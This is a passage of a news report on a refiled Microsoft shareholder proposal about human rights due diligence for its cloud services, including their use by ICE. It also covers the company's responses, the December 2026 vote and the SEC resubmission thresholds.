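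The refiled proposal has slightly fewer backers, but their holdings total more than $300 million, almost four times the 2025 figure. They make the same request but add new examples, several about US immigration enforcement. Investor Advocates for Social Justice cites reports that Immigration and Customs Enforcement tripled its reliance on Microsoft's cloud in the second half of 2025. Microsoft has said it does not believe the agency uses its cloud for mass surveillance, while some of its employees have filed internal ethics reports about the work.

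In October, Microsoft published its 2026 proxy statement, where any reply from the board would appear. The company has given its fullest answer on the Israeli case in the June summary. There it describes its due diligence as continuous and promises to report progress in its annual human rights reports, but it does not offer the assessment of effectiveness that the sisters want.

Shareholders are due to vote on December 8, 2026. Under the existing thresholds, 15% support would normally be enough for the sisters to file again for 2027. But Microsoft could argue that the 2022 resolution dealt with substantially the same subject. That would make this the third vote in five years and raise the minimum to 25%, only slightly below the support the proposal won last time. Microsoft made a similar argument in 2021, when it told the SEC that the sisters and the two investment firms had filed duplicate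 proposals. If the SEC rescinds Rule 14a-8, the federal thresholds will no longer apply.
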